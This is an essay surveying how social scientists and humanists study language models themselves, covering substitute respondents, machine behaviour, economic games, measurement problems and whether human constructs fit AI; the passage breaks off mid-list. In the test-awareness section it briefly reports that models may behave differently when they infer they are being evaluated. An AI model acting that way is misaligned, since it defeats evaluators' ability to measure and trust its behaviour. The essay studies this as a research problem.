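# Can the Social Sciences and Humanities Study AI Systems Directly?

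## From machines as models of people to machines as a subject of study

The social sciences and the humanities study people and the things people make, such as institutions, markets and texts. In the past few years, they have also had to deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluent text on almost any subject and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Researchers have used these systems as substitutes for human subjects and measured how the systems affect their users. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to explain the systems themselves. Scholars disagree about whether their disciplines can do this well and which of their methods would still work.

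Voting shows how the three kinds of work differ. A political scientist can describe a voter to a model, ask how that voter voted, repeat this for thousands of described voters and use the answers to learn about the electorate. This is stand-in research, in which the model takes the place of people and the conclusions are about people. Another researcher might have real voters chat with a model about a political issue and then check whether they changed their minds. This research studies the effect of AI on society. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025), a history of the field, cites several experiments in which such conversations did persuade people. A third researcher might ask why the model answers political questions as it does, whether its leanings hold steady when the wording changes, and which part of its training produced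 them. Direct study like this aims to describe and explain the AI system itself, whether or not the findings apply to people.

Researchers who use a model as a stand-in for people and researchers who study the model itself can work from the same transcript, but they differ on what counts as a failure. If a model answers a survey as no human would, a political scientist can't use it to replace human respondents, but someone studying the model can report the answer as a finding.

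Researchers who study AI systems directly cannot observe many of the properties they want to measure, such as political leaning, extraversion and intelligence. They infer these properties, which they call constructs, from behaviour, such as answers to a questionnaire. Nearly every dispute in this field raises the question of whether answers that support an inference about a person support the same inference about a model.

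### How a language model produces an answer

A language model estimates which token, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) write the estimate as a conditional probability, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". Developers train the network by running it over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the numbers slightly each time to make the token that actually came next more probable. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, has 175 billion of these numbers.

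The system writes by drawing a token at random, weighted by probability, adding it to the text and repeating. Each answer is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible answers, and the same question can get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary.

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, on selected examples and on judgements of its answers, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A company that builds a product on the model then adds written instructions, which users often cannot see, and the user adds a question. The instructions and the question become part of the text that the model continues. Different instructions can change the answers so much that the model presents a different character, or persona.

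An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before continuing. In *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, the computational social scientist Milena Tsvetkova defines an artificial agent more broadly, as anything that takes in information, makes a decision and carries it out. Her definition includes robot vacuums and simple if-then scripts.

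An odd answer from a chatbot might come from the text it was first trained on, its later training, instructions hidden from the user, the wording of the question or chance. Researchers who study chatbots themselves have to distinguish between these causes, while those who use chatbots as stand-ins for people don't need to, as long as the chatbots' answers match people's answers.

### Simon, Woolgar and Wolfe

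The idea of studying machines for their own sake is much older than chatbots. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave it an early and careful defence in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996; first edition 1969). An artefact is the way it is because somebody wanted it that way, and it could easily have been different. Simon set out to explain what an empirical science could then discover about it beyond the designer's intentions.

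Simon answered that researchers make discoveries where an artefact stops fitting its purpose. In ordinary use, a bridge is just a level surface for vehicles, but the properties of its materials begin to show when it is overloaded. Similarly, we can learn about a task by observing a system that adapts perfectly to it, but we learn very little about the system.

He thought computers were a good subject for this kind of science: "We can study them as we would rabbits or chipmunks". He cited the history of time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once. The engineers understood the components, yet most of the early designs had serious faults and most predictions of performance were badly wrong. They had to build the systems and observe how they behaved. This applies even more to language models, since nobody writes the numbers inside them by hand.

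Two pages later, Simon suggested a different use for the computer, which was to test theories about people. He reasoned that a computer organised somewhat like a person could do this if behaviour depends more on how the parts are organised than on what they are made of. The same chapter therefore proposes both studying the machine itself, as one might study a chipmunk, and using it as a model of the mind. The social sciences mostly pursued the second project. Holme and Tsvetkova cover seventy-five years, from the first social simulations to experiments with chatbots, and find one standing criterion of success, that nobody can tell the machine's behaviour from a human's.

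In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, the sociologist Steve Woolgar (1985) asked why his discipline should study only humans. He surveyed contemporary writing on AI and expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, and found that it relied on a few ready-made dichotomies and very elastic notions of intelligence and expertise. One option he recommended was to use AI as an occasion to reassess sociology's central axiom, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour. Joerges, in *Images of Technology in Sociology*, read this as an explicit programme for "treating computers as subjects". Joerges also worried that the new sociologists of technology in general tended to adopt the metaphors of the engineers they studied and use them as theory. That worry still applies to AI, where the engineers' own vocabulary includes "agent" and "reasoning".

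Alan Wolfe, also a sociologist, defended the axiom in a 1991 article, "Mind, Self, Society, and Computer", and at more length in a book. *The Human Difference* (Wolfe 1993) starts from the philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the brain, an organ that processes information, and the mind, which exists only among other minds because it consists in shaping what one does by how others will take it. People can therefore get by on incomplete instructions, since the situation and the other people in it supply the rest. Wolfe borrows an example from Harold Garfinkel, who studied the unspoken rules of everyday talk. A parent remarks that Dana put a penny in a parking meter today "without being picked up", and the listener understands that a four-year-old has grown tall enough to reach the slot. Wolfe doubted that a program could work this out, even if it had the right sense of "picked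 up". In his account, machines follow rules, while people interpret rules and make new ones. He concluded that the tools that work on rocks, beavers and computers will not work on modern people, and that social science is a distinct science because it studies a distinct species.

Part of Wolfe's argument is out of date. He cited the failure of computers at translation as evidence, but today's models translate well and routinely explain sentences like the one about Dana. The rest is true by definition, so no improvement in machines could refute it. Wolfe himself called his test for the human essence in a sense "rigged", because if a mind needs another mind to talk to, no machine talking to a person can pass, however well it performs. Yolgörmez's main objection in *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change* (2019) is that Wolfe defines the social by the human and the human by the social,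 which excludes machines before anyone has examined them. She would rather call social whatever creates new relations by departing from the existing order, which she argues machines can do.

Her objection seems right, but Wolfe also made a claim about method that does not depend on the definition. Social scientists built their tools for subjects who interpret what is going on around them, including the researcher's questions. Success with such subjects is no evidence that a tool works on anything else.

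### Models as substitute respondents

When capable language models arrived, most social scientists who adopted them again used machines as models of people. The best-known early case is the study of American voters by Argyle and colleagues. They described real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, in short first-person texts that each gave up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance and party identification. They then had GPT-3 continue the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" (or 2012, or 2020) and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They counted a probability above 0.5 for the Republican as a Republican vote.

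The researchers used real respondents to correct for the mix of voices in internet text, which does not match the electorate. The vote share P(V) is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(V|B) × P(B). The researchers took P(V|B), the estimate of how a person with a given backstory votes, from the model, and P(B), the mix of backstories, from the survey. They called the method silicon sampling.

| Argyle and colleagues: survey and GPT-3 compared | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
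|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, survey respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican vote, GPT-3 (average probability) | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Individual votes that matched, whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Individual votes that matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Individual votes that matched, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

These are impressive numbers for a model of 2020, and the last election took place after its training text ends, so it cannot simply have memorized the result. The bottom two rows call for some caution because party identification was one of the facts in the backstory. For strong partisans, that fact is nearly enough to predict the vote. For independents, it doesn't help, and the match in 2020 was little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict because they are the least interested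 in politics and the most torn between the parties. That is fair, but they are also the voters researchers would most like to learn something new about.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tried the same thing with laboratory experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They created participants by varying a surname and a title such as Mr or Ms, and ran four published studies on them. In the first three, larger models gave more faithful results than smaller ones, and the largest reproduced the human findings. Since the classic experiments were probably in the models' training text, the researchers changed the details of three of the four studies.

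Models can match the average human response more easily than the variation around it. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people with 34 models on a task in which participants list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible number of words, but none showed the full range of human variation, and pooling several models did not help. One likely reason is that all the participants simulated by one model share the same knowledge, unlike real people. The models tested are now well over a year old, but this explanation does not depend on their age.

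Researchers learned very little about people from this wave of studies, according to Holme and Tsvetkova, who find studies that focus on humans as such "bewilderingly rare" in this literature. They consider experiments that replace people with chatbots valuable mainly as a record of what AI could do at the time, and even that record is inconsistent, since some groups found models slightly more cooperative than humans in economic games and others found them less so. Replication is hard because models change quickly, their answers vary from run to run, and researchers share no common method.

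The main finding of Argyle and colleagues, that GPT-3 contains many biases matching many groups instead of a single bias of its own, describes GPT-3 itself. Much of the research that uses models as stand-ins for people has accidentally studied the models directly. It does this rather poorly, because it scores a model only by how far it differs from people and leaves out behaviour that has no human counterpart.

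### Models as social actors

The most pointed recent criticism of the substitution debate comes from two physicists who work on complex systems. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that whether a model can replace a person in the laboratory is a legitimate question, but that events have overtaken it. People outside the laboratory have begun to use models in place of their own deliberation about symptoms, contracts, pensions and failing relationships. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that the field has looked "in the less important direction" by focusing on models as research substitutes.

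By delegation, they mean taking a model's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or reduced thought. Asking a model for background information does not count. They also admit that nobody has yet shown delegation to be widespread, since most studies record what people intend to do or say they do, and few observe their behavior.

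They then argue that social scientists should study models as social actors "in a functional sense". Drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, they define a social actor as any entity whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system. The qualifier keeps consciousness and moral agency out of the claim, but it also makes the claim easy to satisfy, since a traffic light influences behaviour too. The argument therefore has to rest on the scale of the models' influence and the range of decisions it affects.

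Their programme has four parts:

1. Describe the behavioural profiles of models: the values, rules of thumb and patterns of decision that they reliably show.
2. Find out how those profiles vary with a model's design, training data, further training and setting of use.
3. Measure how exposure to a model's advice changes human behaviour, at once, over repeated use and across a population.
4. Analyse the loop that forms when people whom models have influenced produce the text on which developers train the next models.

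Only the first two parts are direct study. For these, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno sketch an experiment in which researchers give several models matched descriptions of a decision, vary who is asking, what is at stake and the cultural context, and test how stable the advice is. They predict that models with similar training will give correlated advice on morally or socially weighty matters, even when the wording differs. They say strong diversity across models would count against this prediction if the prompt and subject area were held constant.

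They want the profiles because of what models do to people, much as epidemiologists study a virus because of the disease it causes. That is a good reason, but it leaves open what the profiles describe. Researchers developed the constructs "values" and "rules of thumb" by studying human beings. A model that gives consistent advice about pensions may have something like a value, or it may be repeating a pattern in what people have written about pensions. The proposed experiment would not by itself distinguish between these possibilities.

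The question is whether the social sciences and humanities can study AI systems as subjects in their own right, and whether doing so requires new theories, data and methods or only careful adaptation of existing ones. One camp, which includes Tsvetkova and the field of machine behaviour, holds that AI is a new object of study but that researchers can repurpose existing behavioural methods for it. Others argue that concepts such as intelligence and personality are too closely tied to humans, where they originated, to fit AI systems, so the subject needs its own concepts. A third view classes models with print and markets, as cultural and social technologies through which people use information that others produced, and rejects the comparison with an individual. Some in the humanities argue that because models work in language and culture, understanding them takes interpretation as well as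 measurement.

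## The case for adapting the methods of behavioural science

Economists cannot observe people's attitudes to risk directly, so they offer people gambles, record which ones they accept and infer the attitudes that would explain those choices. Psychologists use much the same method with people, and ethologists use it with animals. They control what the subject encounters, record what it does and infer what they cannot observe. Language models are opaque too, so the argument goes that they present behavioural scientists with a familiar problem. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, recalls realising that this black box would be "as difficult to understand as humans".

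*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework that researchers from sixteen institutions drew up after a 2025 workshop, is the fullest recent statement of the case. It recommends behavioural methods for language-model agents that can take an almost open-ended range of actions and whose makers disclose neither the training data nor the training procedure, so that outsiders can observe only what the agents do. It does not recommend them for a machine like a robot vacuum cleaner, because anyone who can read its program can work out what it will do.

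Models are in some respects easier to study than people. The group points out that a researcher can change one thing in a model's instructions, hold everything else fixed and observe the response as often as she likes. She can also repeat a question in a new conversation, where the model can answer with no memory of the first time, whereas a person would remember having answered it.

### Machine behaviour and Tinbergen's four questions

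In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) took up Simon's call for a science of the artificial and proposed to study intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour. Calling a machine an actor does not imply that it is morally responsible. It is useful to know when dogs bite, for example, even though we hold their owners responsible.

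At the time, most people studying machine behaviour were the engineers who had built the machines. Engineers test whether a machine does its job, for example whether a driverless car can cope with bad weather. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to know how aggressively the car overtakes and how it divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians. Few engineers have training in the experiments and statistics needed to answer such questions. Behavioural scientists do, although they may not understand the machine well.

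Rahwan and colleagues organised the field around four questions borrowed from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology. Tinbergen held that a behaviour has four complementary kinds of explanation. A full account of why a bird sings as it does, for example, must include both what the bird learned and how its species evolved.

- **Mechanism** asks what triggers the behaviour and produces it on the spot. A driverless car changes lanes because of its driving policy, and also because of how sharply its sensors detect objects and how quickly its steering responds.
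- **Development** asks how this particular machine acquired the behaviour. A trading program that learns from the results of its own trades can pick up peculiar short-term strategies that nobody wrote into it.
- **Function** asks what the behaviour does, in its present surroundings, that keeps it going. A social media site that maximises engagement may shut its users into groups of the like-minded. The practice can persist anyway, because sites that don't maximise engagement may lose out to those that do.
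- **Evolution** asks about the longer history. Developers reuse old components in new settings, so some algorithms may attend to certain features of their input only because those features mattered in an early success.

The fourth question needs the most adapting. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, while a software update can copy one car's new behaviour to millions of others at once. Machines also have designers with aims. Rahwan and colleagues warned against treating machines too much like people or animals, since machines may show forms of intelligence that are "qualitatively different—even alien".

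Tinbergen's questions seem to be the safest thing this camp borrows, because they don't refer to any human trait. One can ask them about a bird, a car or a chatbot without assuming that it is generous or extraverted. For the same reason, they give little guidance on how to run a particular experiment.

### Machine psychology

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) runs psychology experiments on language models as though the models were participants. It focuses mostly on how the models' outputs relate to their inputs, rather than on their inner workings. One reason is that university researchers can question a commercial model even when the company keeps its internals secret. Another is that many interesting behaviours appear only in very large models, where methods that trace behaviour to individual components work least well.

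They put little trust in asking a model what it is like. Answers to questions about personality or morality change with the prompt, so they advise treating such a result as a property of one model under one set of instructions. They prefer experiments that begin with a hypothesis about what the subject should do if it has a certain ability, and what it should do instead if it doesn't.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, follow this pattern. In a classic version for children, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a second cupboard while he is away. The child must say where the boy will look. A child who keeps track of the boy's belief names the first cupboard, while one who only keeps track of the chocolate names the second. A model could also name the first cupboard because the story appears many times in its training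 data. Researchers therefore need a control, such as a version in which the boy watches his mother move the chocolate. If the model still names the first cupboard, it is repeating the familiar answer rather than keeping track of the boy's belief. Hagendorff and colleagues report that GPT-3 struggled with tests of this kind and that later models passed them more and more reliably.

A failed test needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one, because failure doesn't always mean the ability is missing. People who can do arithmetic still make mistakes in easy sums. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish performance from competence. The distinction applies to models too, since a model may fail under one prompt and succeed under another.

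In early studies, models reasoned more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract ones, as people do. GPT-3 also made several of the errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. In several studies, these errors had largely disappeared by the next generation of models. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that either the newer models reasoned better or the tests had leaked into their training text. We can't tell which from the models' behaviour alone.

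The approach can also answer Tinbergen's question about how a behaviour develops. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Hagendorff and colleagues cite researchers who traced this ability to features of the training data, such as items appearing in bursts rather than evenly. Those researchers found this by changing what the model learned from, which nobody could do in an experiment on a child.

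A recent experiment showed more than whether models pass or fail a test. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* put 24 scenarios to twelve models, from families that included Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models had to judge the same act of help from the helper's side and from the side of the person helped. They tracked how much help a situation called for as accurately as people did, but eleven of the twelve distinguished less between the two points of view than people did. An ordinary social psychology design was enough to establish this specific, repeatable fact about the models. The paper's further conclusion, that models do not answer "from a position within" a social situation, is an interpretation of that fact.

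### Working out an objective from choices

*Machine behaviour* and *Machine Psychology* say little about economics, but *AI Behavioral Science* adds the field's tools, above all revealed preference. Economists use this method to infer what people value from what they choose when the options and prices vary. Applied to a model, it yields an as-if objective, the goal that best accounts for the model's choices, with no claim that the model holds that goal. The paper also proposes standards for reporting such studies. It ties direct study to two other lines of work, using AI as a research tool and studying how people and AI interact, on the grounds that researchers can't rely on a model as an instrument until they know how it behaves.

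Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of this kind in *A Turing Test*. They had ChatGPT play a series of economic games and compared its choices with people's. When its choices differed from typical human behaviour, they were usually more altruistic and cooperative. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT acted as if it were maximising the average of its own payoff and its partner's.

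An invented example shows how such an inference works. Suppose a model can keep a token or give it to another player. The token is worth 1 if the model keeps it and *m* if the other player gets it, and the model chooses as if it valued the other player's payoff at *a* times its own. Giving the token away is then worth *a* × *m* to the model, so it gives whenever *a* × *m* > 1, or *a* > 1/*m*. The estimate for ChatGPT corresponds to *a* = 1, which means it chose as if it valued both players' payoffs equally.

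The researcher now varies *m*. At *m* = 1 the model keeps the token, so *a* must be below 1. At *m* = 2 it gives the token away, so *a* must be above 0.5. These two choices narrow *a* to between 0.5 and 1, and they yield predictions that could turn out wrong. At *m* = 3, giving would be worth more than 1.5, so the model should give. At *m* = 0.5, giving would be worth less than 0.5, so it should keep.

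Then she rewords the prompt without changing the payoffs. The model keeps the token at *m* = 2 and gives it away only at *m* = 4. By the same reasoning, *a* now lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

| Invented example | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 | Implied value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | keeps | gives | gives | between 0.5 and 1 |
| Reworded prompt | keeps | keeps | gives | between 0.25 and 0.5 |

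The two ranges do not overlap, so no single value of *a* fits both rows. No fixed rule that depends only on payoffs can produce both sets of choices, because at *m* = 2 the payoffs are identical under both wordings but the choices differ. The researcher can report a value of *a* for each wording, or she can report that *a* ran from 0.25 to 1 over the wordings she tried. She can't report the model's objective without stating the prompt. The group accepts that choices identify an as-if objective only for the contexts and prompts used to elicit it.

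Real models show shifts of this sort. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with the dictator game. A player in this game receives 100 units of money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The model gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous". People give about 28% on average, not much more than the model gave with the selfish prompt.

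"Selfish" is an instruction, so this is more than sensitivity to wording, and a model that ignored the instruction would be a worse assistant. The result shows that a measured level of generosity is a property of the model and the character its prompt assigns, taken together. It also shows that the neutral prompt is hardly neutral, since its result is within three percentage points of the generous prompt's.

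The estimate can also differ between games. Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several chatbots and found that they put more weight on fairness than people do, but that their preferences over payoffs could be inconsistent from game to game.

Trust games show why a single measure is rarely enough. One player sends points to another, who then decides how many to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), people and three language models all sent about half of their points in a one-shot game, but the models returned 23% to 32% and people returned 17%. A researcher who had looked only at the first move would have missed this difference. The first move is also harder to interpret, because a player may send points out of generosity or in the hope of getting more back. The player who returns points in a one-shot game has nothing further to gain, so the second move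 is better evidence of how much that player values the other's payoff.

### Four problems of measurement

Besides lacking a common method, early experimenters on models often published results that others could not check. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents a software package for running such experiments, notes that researchers frequently left out details of their methods. *AI Behavioral Science* calls for agreed standards and gives reasons why models need their own. Some of those reasons concern what is being studied, since companies change their models without notice and one model can have several behavioural profiles. The four problems below would arise even if a researcher studied one fixed model.

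**Random outputs.** A model's answers vary from draw to draw, so the group treats the distribution of answers as the thing to measure. They want researchers to report at least the number of draws, the temperature and the spread of answers, instead of only the most common answer. If one model gives its token away in 51 of 100 draws and another does so in 99, their most common answer is the same, although they behave very differently. In the invented example above, the clean switch from keeping to giving would become a gradual rise in how often the model gives, and the researcher might take the value of *m* at which it gives half the time as the switching point.

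Hagendorff and colleagues suggest setting the temperature to zero, or fixing the random seed, when a study must be exactly repeatable. But a temperature of zero removes the spread of answers that the newer standard calls for, so taking many draws with recorded seeds seems better for describing a model. Zhang and colleagues avoided sampling. They took the model's probabilities for the ten most likely next tokens, kept the tokens that were valid amounts of money, rescaled their probabilities and calculated the weighted average amount. This method requires access to the probabilities, which researchers may not have for a commercial model.

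**Sensitivity to wording.** Framing affects people too, and behavioural economists have documented many cases. A researcher can usually test only a few framings on people but can test thousands on a model. The group therefore asks that each result come with a sensitivity profile, which records how much the result changes across a set of paraphrases and formats. Comparisons between two models, or between one model at two dates, should use these profiles. The table for the invented example is a very small profile, with two wordings.

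*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses such a design to test whether sadness changes giving in a dictator game. The game comes in several wordings with the same meaning, at every whole-dollar stake from $5 to $15. Among models that reason before they answer, inducing sadness raised giving, as it tends to in people, while other models showed weaker and less consistent effects. Because the effect was measured over many wordings and stakes, it is less likely to be due to the wording of a single prompt.

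Hagendorff and colleagues also point out some known quirks of models that experiments should control for. For instance, models can give too much weight to whatever comes last in a prompt, so researchers should shuffle the order of the answer options.

Choosing the wordings is hard, and the group calls it an open problem. Two prompts that look equivalent may give a model different information. The group cites George Gui and Olivier Toubia, who told a model that a product's price was high and found that it also inferred high prices at competitors. If a reworded prompt carries extra information, a change in the answer may be a sensible response rather than a sign of instability. Someone has to judge which differences in wording should not matter, because statistics cannot determine this.

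**Test awareness.** People who know they are in an experiment sometimes behave the way they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Models trained on human feedback may likewise behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated. The group mentions this only briefly, citing work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, and proposes no specific remedy.

This is the least developed part of the framework. More paraphrases will not help if they all look like a test, and a dictator game almost always does. Experimenters who work with people disguise the purpose of a study or observe behaviour in ordinary settings. The group does want to assess AI agents in the wild as well as in the laboratory, and comparing the two could show whether a laboratory result holds in real use. But that comparison would need records of real use, where the researcher does not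 control the situation.

**Familiarity with the literature.** A frontier model may have read much of behavioural science, including the classic experiments and the results people expect from them. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise the many studies that copied published tests word for word. They recommend changing the wording, characters, order and actions, or using a program to generate new tasks. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai took this precaution in most of their simulations.

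Changing the details of an experiment prevents a model from reciting a particular text, but does less to stop it from recognising a famous structure. A dictator game with new details is still a choice about how much to give to someone who cannot respond, and a model that recognises it may also have learned what people usually do. The best protection is probably to test predictions in situations for which no published answer exists.

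### Whether the methods presuppose their constructs

A researcher who follows all of this advice still assumes that there is something to measure. Most of the properties that machine psychologists borrow are constructs, as *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) points out, and psychologists learned to infer them by studying humans. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) adds that many psychological tasks rely on hidden assumptions and a cultural context that do not carry over cleanly to machines, which have no lived experience. Comparing a model's score with a person's also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both.

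The dictator game illustrates the difficulty. Economists read a gift as altruism because a purely self-interested player would give nothing, but that reading depends on the player wanting the money. A language model that "keeps" 54 units has nothing to spend them on, and when it "gives" 46 it has written a number. As with consistent advice about pensions, the answer may only repeat a pattern in what people have written. If so, calling it altruism assumes what the experiment was supposed to show.

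*What are we really measuring?* makes a related argument, using language models to test whether the answers to a psychological questionnaire can be imitated. If a system that works by purely linguistic means can reproduce the pattern of answers, the pattern alone cannot establish that the psychological trait lies behind it. The questionnaire can still be useful, but researchers who use it have to show that it measures more than regularities of language. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* suggests that researchers readily infer such traits because they see a model's fluent answers but not its billions of parameters, so metaphors from cognitive psychology come naturally.

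Defenders of adaptation can reply that an as-if description is not meant to report what goes on inside a model. In the invented example, *a* is a number that summarises some choices and predicts others. It is useful if the predictions hold, whether or not anything in the model should be called altruism, and the researcher revises or drops it if they fail. On this view, one may call *a* "the weight on the other player's payoff" without interpreting it further.

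Hagendorff and colleagues defend a stronger position, that psychological terms can help to explain a model's behaviour even when no particular part of the network corresponds to them. They say the same is true of people, since the mental terms we use for one another don't match specific sets of nerve cells either. The objection has more force against this position than against the claim that a model *acts as if* it were generous, which is a prediction about its next choice. Anyone who explains the choice by the model's generosity also needs a reason to prefer that explanation to others that fit the same answers.

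The more modest reply seems logically sound to me, but its value depends on how well the predictions generalize to new situations. *AI Behavioral Science* admits that this is an open empirical question, and that as-if objectives might be more or less stable in AI than in people. The inconsistencies that Xie and colleagues found between games are evidence against stability.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence on the other side by looking inside their model. They worried that behaviour alone doesn't reveal its source. A model that gives generously in one game may have learned a general pattern of social choice, or may be responding to cues specific to that game. To find out which, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked the features that differed most between the generous prompt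 and the selfish one, and combined them into a single adjustment they could add to or subtract from the model's activity.

Zhang and colleagues derived the adjustment from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. In a trust game with no persona in the prompt, the model invested 16.4% of its money on average. Pushing its activity in the generous direction raised this to 43.2%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 2.8%. The same adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not just raising or lowering whatever number the model gave. In this one small model, then, choices in different games depend partly on shared internal features, which is a reason to expect some predictions to carry over between games. They do not conclude that the features work like human altruism.

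However, judging an estimate by its predictions can expose errors only in the situations researchers think to test, and behavioural scientists have so far taken most of those situations from experiments on people. A researcher could correctly predict a model's choices in every game in the human literature and never encounter the "alien" behaviour that Rahwan and colleagues warned about.

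## The case that concepts made for humans do not fit AI systems

Behavioural scientists who adapt their methods to AI models usually keep the vocabulary they use for people. They write about a model's generosity, personality or intelligence, even when they add that they mean only that the model behaves as if it had these traits. Critics from four fields think this vocabulary is where the problems begin. Their arguments are independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Not all of these arguments support the conclusion that direct study needs new concepts.

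### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call it an "ontological error" to give a model a personality or intelligence test and read the score as a measurement of the human trait. They illustrate the error with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot has died.

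Sühr and colleagues base their argument on how psychologists make a test. Psychologists start from a theory, such as the Big Five, which describes personality by five traits, including extraversion. They write questions that should separate people high in a trait from people low in it. They give the questions to a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and check whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts. They replace the questions that fail and try again. A score from the finished test can be used to describe a new person from that population. A language model doesn't come from that population, and researchers who give it the test regularly skip the checks. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the model's score has no established meaning.

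The problem may be a population mismatch or a construct mismatch. Sühr and colleagues use the term "population mismatch" for cases like giving young children the SAT, an American university entrance test. Similarly, a heart-rate monitor can correctly read a newborn's resting pulse as 130, which is normal for a baby but would worry an adult's doctor, so adult norms don't apply. The robot arm is a construct mismatch because it has no pulse, so no set of norms would help. For extraversion, a population mismatch would mean that models do differ in extraversion but the human questions detect it badly. A construct mismatch would mean that extraversion is not among the regularities in how models behave, because psychologists derived it from creatures with bodies and social lives.

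Researchers can address a population mismatch by writing new questions and calibrating them on models, but a construct mismatch requires new constructs. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust may be meaningless for models, and that other dimensions, which they don't yet name, might distinguish models well even though they would make no sense for people.

A defender of adaptation can accept nearly all of this and conclude only that the tests need recalibrating. Sühr and colleagues report that models' answers to a personality test do not correlate as people's do. But they acknowledge that this could mean that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in models, and that nobody can prove models have no personality. The evidence that the construct does not fit models is therefore weaker than the evidence that something is wrong with the scores. Their plan for finding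 new constructs also follows psychologists' own procedure of theory, questions, sample and statistical check, so it would replace the human concepts but keep the human sciences' method for developing them.

### What makes an output mean something

When a model agrees with the statement "I enjoy parties", the researcher who records the answer assumes it means something about the model. Philosophers of language ask what could make that assumption true. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, approach the question through an invented neural network called SmartCredit, which reads a loan applicant's financial and social media records and produces a credit score. An applicant called Lucie gets 550, and the bank turns her down as a high risk. She asks what makes the number mean that she is a high risk.

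For an ordinary program, she could find the answer in the code. If a program prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying every smaller divisor and finding none that works, its steps explain why the output is about primeness. SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections between its units, and tracing them yields no such explanation. Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to look anyway. They hold that meaning depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, a view philosophers call externalism. A banknote's value similarly depends on what people do with it, so examining its atoms would not explain why it is valuable.

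Externalists, however, developed their theories by thinking about people. One externalist theory says that Jones's visual experience represents a snake, and not just a thin region of black, red and yellow, because his ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes. SmartCredit has no ancestors, so if the theory is right as it stands, SmartCredit's outputs mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever conclude instead that the theory wrongly treats some accidental features of human life as essential to meaning.

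Cappelen and Dever call their repair "anthropocentric abstraction", which means looking for the general pattern of which the human case is one instance. They try it on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, which has three steps. Somebody gives a thing a name, as parents do with a baby. Other people pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing. A later speaker can then refer to that thing through the chain of earlier speakers, even if she knows almost nothing about it. SmartCredit never names or points at anything and has no intentions. But its designers trained it by giving it thousands of old cases labelled high risk or low risk, scoring its outputs against the labels and adjusting its connections to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training plays the role of the original naming, so the output means "high risk" because training tied it to that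 property.

The hard part is deciding how much to abstract. If the theory says only that meaning comes from some relation to the environment, it explains nothing. Even a more careful version leaves choices open:

- **Labels.** Suppose a programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If meaning follows what she intended, the output still means "high risk". If it follows what the labelled cases really have in common, the output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C".
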